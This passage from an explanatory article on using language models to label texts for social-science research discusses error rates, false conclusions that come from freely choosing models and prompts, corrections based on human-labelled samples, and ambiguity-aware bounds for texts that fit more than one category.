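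Liu tested voting only on TREC. On PolitiFact, where most of the grades were wrong, voting might well have made the errors more consistent, a risk Liu acknowledges.

Voting across models has similar effects. Nakamura and colleagues found that taking the majority label of their models raised agreement with individual human coders by 0.07 on Krippendorff's alpha. Taking the majority label of the human coders raised agreement with individual models by 0.08. The researchers caution that a vote can override a defensible minority reading. Voting also hides disagreement over a text, so anyone who uses it should keep the separate labels.

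### From wrong labels to wrong conclusions

Even a few errors can produce a false result if they fall mainly on one group of texts. Suppose 20% of 2,000 local news reports and 20% of 2,000 national ones describe a protest. A model labels every national report correctly but misses a quarter of the protests in local reports. Its labels are 97.5% accurate, yet they show protests in 15% of local reports and 20% of national ones, a gap that chance would produce in fewer than one in 10,000 studies. The model could give the same labels however the prompt is worded, and rewording it would then repeat the false finding.

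*Large Language Model Hacking* measured how often this happens. The researchers replicated 37 labelling tasks from 21 datasets, using 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis with the original labels, mostly from human annotators, and again with the labels from each model and prompt.

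They counted three kinds of wrong conclusion. A false positive is a significant difference that the original labels don't show, a miss is a failure to find one that they do show, and a reversal is a significant difference in the opposite direction. False positives can occur only where there is no true difference, and misses and reversals only where there is one, so the overall risk averages the two situations:

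risk = (false positives + misses + reversals) / 2.

| Source of the labels | Overall risk | False positives | Misses | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31% | 26% | 32% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 32% | 26% | 32% | 5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 29% | 37% | 7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 50% | 26% | 59% | 16% |
| Random labels | 53% | 8% | 93% | 4% |

Random labels rarely produce false positives because random errors affect both groups about equally. The models produced more than three times as many false positives as random labels did, so their errors must often have affected one group more than the other, as with the overlooked local protests. Higher accuracy reduced this risk on average, but when the task was to label whether a child's essay mentions being a housewife, some model and prompt combinations with an F1 score of 0.93 still led to wrong conclusions half the time.

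Some of these conclusions were wrong by only a small margin. A tiny change in the labels can move a result across the significance threshold. For GPT-4o, about two in five of the wrong conclusions came from estimates that did not differ significantly from those based on the original labels. All 18 models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

A researcher looking for a particular result could choose among the seven best models and their prompts to produce a false positive for 70% of the hypotheses with no true difference. For 59%, at least one of those models gave the false positive under two or more prompts. A finding that also appears under a second prompt is therefore not much more reliable if the researcher was free to choose the model and both prompts. *Large Language Model Hacking* recommends registering the models and prompts in advance and reporting the results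 from all of them.

### Task and prompt as sources of risk

The study also used a regression to estimate which factors best predicted a wrong conclusion. Differences between tasks accounted for 21% of the variance that the regression explained. Two features of the prompt, whether it contained worked examples and whether it was long or short, together accounted for about 0.1%. This suggests that the task matters much more than those two features, but it provides little evidence about rewording because the regression had no term for differences between paraphrases.

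Better wording can also make labels more accurate, but the regression included accuracy as a separate factor, so that benefit was counted as an effect of accuracy. The gap in F1 between a model's best and worst prompts averaged more than 10 percentage points. All the factors together explained only 15% of the variation in whether a conclusion was wrong, and differences between tasks explained about 3% of the total variation.

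The differences between tasks don't match the division between facts and interpretation either. The table shows the risk for Llama 3.1 70B, one of the best open models in the study.

| Task | Main basis of the label | Risk of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Whether statements in AI-written biographies are supported | Facts | 62% |
| Whether news articles are fake | Facts | 42% |
| Whether headlines are misinformation | Facts | 35% |
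| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | Facts | 39% |
| Framing of tweets and news about content moderation and politics (five tasks) | Interpretation | 34–53% |
| Political leaning of news articles | Interpretation | 47% |
| Manifesto sentences on social policy, liberal or conservative | Interpretation | 21% |
| Manifesto sentences on economic policy, left or right | Interpretation | 7% |

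The three fact-checking tasks average 46%, the five framing tasks 43% and the three interpretive ideology tasks 25%. The fact-checking tasks were therefore not among the safest, as they should have been if stored facts made labels trustworthy as well as stable. The riskiest fact-checking task used biographies of 183 people chosen to range from famous to obscure, and a model is likely to know little about the obscure ones.

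These averages aren't enough to rank the two kinds of task in general. The tasks also differ in the number of texts, categories and hypotheses. Crowd workers supplied the answer key for the headlines, so it may partly reflect which headlines look like misinformation. The risk on economic policy is probably low partly because the researchers kept only sentences on which more than 80% of crowd workers had agreed.

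That selection also explains why *Large Language Model Hacking* appears to conflict with Nakamura and colleagues, who found that labels were less stable on texts that had divided human coders. The paper found no significant correlation between human agreement on a task and the risk of a wrong conclusion. But the researchers had removed the texts on which annotators disagreed, so that they could treat the remaining labels as correct. Among the tasks for which they could measure agreement after this step, all but five had a perfect alpha of 1, and a correlation is hard to detect when agreement varies so little.

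The two results are compatible. Nakamura and colleagues found that labels for the unanimous texts were almost as stable in the less reliable studies as in the more reliable ones, so once the ambiguous texts are removed, human agreement on the task as a whole should no longer predict much. But *Large Language Model Hacking* shows that human agreement does not guarantee safety, because models led to many wrong conclusions even on texts that people found clear.

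### Correcting estimates with human labels

A random sample of human labels can correct an estimate as well as reveal errors. To estimate how many texts belong to a category, researchers can use

corrected share = model's share in all texts + (human share in the sample − model's share in the sample).

Suppose a model labels 30% of 10,000 speeches populist. In a random sample of 500, human coders label 24% populist and the model labels 30%. Subtracting the 6-point difference from the model's overall share gives a corrected share of 24%. This works even for stable errors, because the correction depends only on the size of the difference in the sample, not its cause.

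The precision of the corrected share depends on how often the model and the coders differ. Suppose 8% of speeches are labeled populist only by the model, and another 2% only by the coders. The corrected share then has a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for the 500 human labels alone. The model's labels add as much precision as about 450 more human labels. But if the model and the coders differed on 25% of speeches, the corrected share would be less precise than the human labels alone.

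More elaborate methods apply the same principle to regressions. *Large Language Model Hacking* tested two of them. Design-based supervised learning combines the model's labels with human labels for a sample of texts, each chosen with a known probability. Confidence-driven inference sends humans more of the texts that the model is predicted to get wrong, corrects the estimate for this uneven sampling, and uses the human labels to set how much weight to give the model's labels.

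Both methods greatly reduced false positives, and confidence-driven inference brought them down to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels. Replacing some of the model's labels with human ones still left false positives at 30 to 38%. However, the corrections also missed many more true differences, and in some cases the share missed rose by as much as 60 percentage points. The corrections removed the false precision of the uncorrected labels, and small samples often contained too little information to detect an effect.

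Using only human labels did better on average than any method that included the model's labels. With 1,000 human labels, the overall risk of a wrong conclusion was about 20%. With 100, the false positive rate was around 10%, but a sample that small can detect only large effects. If a category appears in 20% of one group's texts and 30% of another's, a comparison using 50 human labels per group has only about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference. With 500 per group, the chance is about 95%.

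The choice therefore depends on which mistake would be worse and how many texts people can label. For a surprising new claim, a corrected estimate or a human-only sample is much safer. For an exploratory search, where missing an effect is the worse mistake, uncorrected labels may be good enough for deciding what to examine next. The human sample can also help researchers choose a model. Picking whichever of the 18 models best matched the human labels reduced the risk by about 4 percentage points compared with always using GPT-4o.

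All these methods assume that the human labels are right. A correction can't help with texts on which careful people disagree, because it treats one coder's reading, or the majority's, as the truth.

### Checking labels that depend on facts

For a knowledge-anchored task, researchers should find out whether the model has the facts before they measure how stable its labels are. The quickest check is to compare the dates of the events with the model's knowledge cutoff. Claims about later events need a source, however the prompt is worded. Claims about events in the last months before the cutoff may need one too, because less had been written about them when training ended.

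Coverage within the training period is harder to judge. One approach is to ask the model open questions about the facts behind a sample of claims, without giving it grades to choose from. If the claim is that a state's budget doubled in ten years, the model should be able to give both budgets at least approximately. Asking in several ways matters, because models often fail to recall a fact they have stored when asked about it from an unfamiliar direction. A model that can't give either figure but grades the claim "mostly false" under every wording is probably guessing from how the claim sounds.

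Researchers then need to measure the model's accuracy on claims with known answers, broken down by grade, topic and source. They should compare it with the accuracy of giving every claim the same answer. On PolitiFact's claims, answering "false" every time would have beaten GPT-4o mini. They should also count how often the model uses each grade and check which claims it abstains on, because dropping those claims may leave mainly ones about famous people and well-known events.

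If the model lacks the facts, better wording won't supply them. Providing sources can, as the summaries of PolitiFact's articles did, but the label then depends on how the model reads the source and compares it with the claim. Stability therefore has to be tested again with the sources in the prompt. An irrelevant or mistaken source can also produce the same wrong label across different wordings, so the search results are worth checking separately from the labels.

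Some fact-checks call for judgement even when the facts are known, such as choosing between "half true" and "mostly true". To help locate the problem, researchers can have the model label first whether each factual statement in the claim is accurate, and then whether the claim leaves out something important. They can check the accuracy labels against records and treat the omission label as interpretive.

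### Checking labels that depend on interpretation

For an interpretive task, the trusted answer is what careful readers would decide by following the codebook. If the codebook is vague, there is little to check the model against. Nakamura and colleagues therefore propose a workflow that starts with the codebook's rules and uses disagreement to find where those rules need work.

The researchers first write a codebook that defines the concept and explains how to recognise it. They apply it by hand to a small random sample, discuss the difficult cases and revise the rules. Next, they run several models on further texts and review the ones on which the models disagree, since these are more likely than random texts to reveal gaps in the rules. They repeat the process until clearer instructions no longer settle the remaining disagreements. At this stage, they should also drop any model that agrees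 with people much less often than people agree with one another, because its disagreements may only reflect the model's weakness.

Explicit rules seem to be the most useful part of the prompt. Nakamura and colleagues tried 64 versions of each prompt on seven open models. Adding classification rules raised agreement with the human coders by about 3 percentage points on average. Standard wording for the labels added 1.6 points, giving the model a role added 1.3, and asking for step-by-step reasoning added 0.6. These gains are small, but they are averages that include many texts the models would have labeled correctly with any prompt.

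Researchers should vary the wording at the end of this process, once the definition is fixed. If they reword a prompt while the rules are still unclear, they can't tell whether a label changed because of the phrasing or because the versions implied different rules. They should also run the same prompt more than once to see how many labels change without rewording. A human reader then checks each text whose label depends on the wording, and may find that a rule or some context is missing, or that either label is reasonable.

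Researchers still need to hand-check a random sample when the models agree, because all of the models may apply the everyday sense of a word such as "protest" instead of an unusual definition in the codebook. Reviewing only the texts that the models label differently would not reveal this error. Agreement figures should also come from the random sample, because the disputed texts are harder than the rest and would make the labels for the whole corpus look less reliable than they are.

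### Texts with more than one defensible label

After the researchers have done all this, some texts may still fit two categories. Forcing each of them into one makes the final estimate look more certain than it is. Nakamura and colleagues propose reporting the range of results that different defensible labels would allow, which they call ambiguity-aware bounds. For the share of texts in a category, the range is

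lowest share = (clear texts in the category) / (all texts)

highest share = (clear texts in the category + ambiguous texts) / (all texts).

If 1,000 speeches include 250 that clearly contain emotive rhetoric and 150 that are ambiguous, the share containing emotive rhetoric is between 25% and 40%. The width of that range is the proportion of ambiguous speeches. Adding more speeches of the same kind would not narrow the range, but a codebook that settled some of the ambiguous cases would.

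Nobody can review every text in a large corpus for ambiguity, so the method uses disagreement among models as a rough guide and corrects it with a random sample. For each text i, the adjusted measure is

Ãᵢ = Âᵢ + (Sᵢ / π) × (Aᵢ − Âᵢ).

Âᵢ is the estimate from the models' disagreement, Aᵢ is 1 if a human reviewer finds the text ambiguous and 0 if not, Sᵢ is 1 if the text is in the reviewed sample and 0 if not, and π is the probability that a text is in the sample. If models disagree on 10% of texts, both overall and in the sample, but reviewers find 15% of the sample ambiguous, the corrected estimates Ãᵢ average 15%. The researchers advise reviewers to call a text ambiguous whenever they can't rule out another defensible label, because including too many texts only widens the range, while leaving some out could make it falsely narrow.

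The method was applied to a study of which countries describe climate change as a security issue at the United Nations. The original study argued that the five permanent members of the Security Council gain from this description because it moves the issue into a body they control. Reviewers found 24 of 200 randomly chosen passages ambiguous. One passage called climate change "a grave threat to humankind's survival", which fits the part of the definition about existential threats, but the passage didn't suggest that the Security Council should deal with it.

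For a regression, the bounds depend on which countries' passages are ambiguous. A coefficient is a weighted sum of the labels,

β = Σ wᵢYᵢ,

where Yᵢ is 1 if passage i uses security language and wᵢ is a weight that depends on the country and the other variables. The lowest possible coefficient comes from labelling an ambiguous passage "yes" when its weight is negative and "no" when it is positive. The highest comes from doing the opposite. When Nakamura and colleagues calculated this range for all 4,525 passages, they found that different defensible labels could even reverse the sign of a coefficient. An ordinary regression on the models' labels gave a much more precise estimate, and so did design-based supervised learning, because both assume that every passage has one right label.

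The bounds are deliberately cautious, and probably wider than any consistent reading of the codebook would produce. To reach either end of the range, a coder might have to count a phrase about survival as security language in a French speech but not in a speech from Fiji, while a consistent coder would treat both the same way. Running the regression under each plausible version of the disputed rule would give a narrower set of results and show which version the conclusion depends on. The bounds are more useful when researchers can't reduce the ambiguity to a few such versions.
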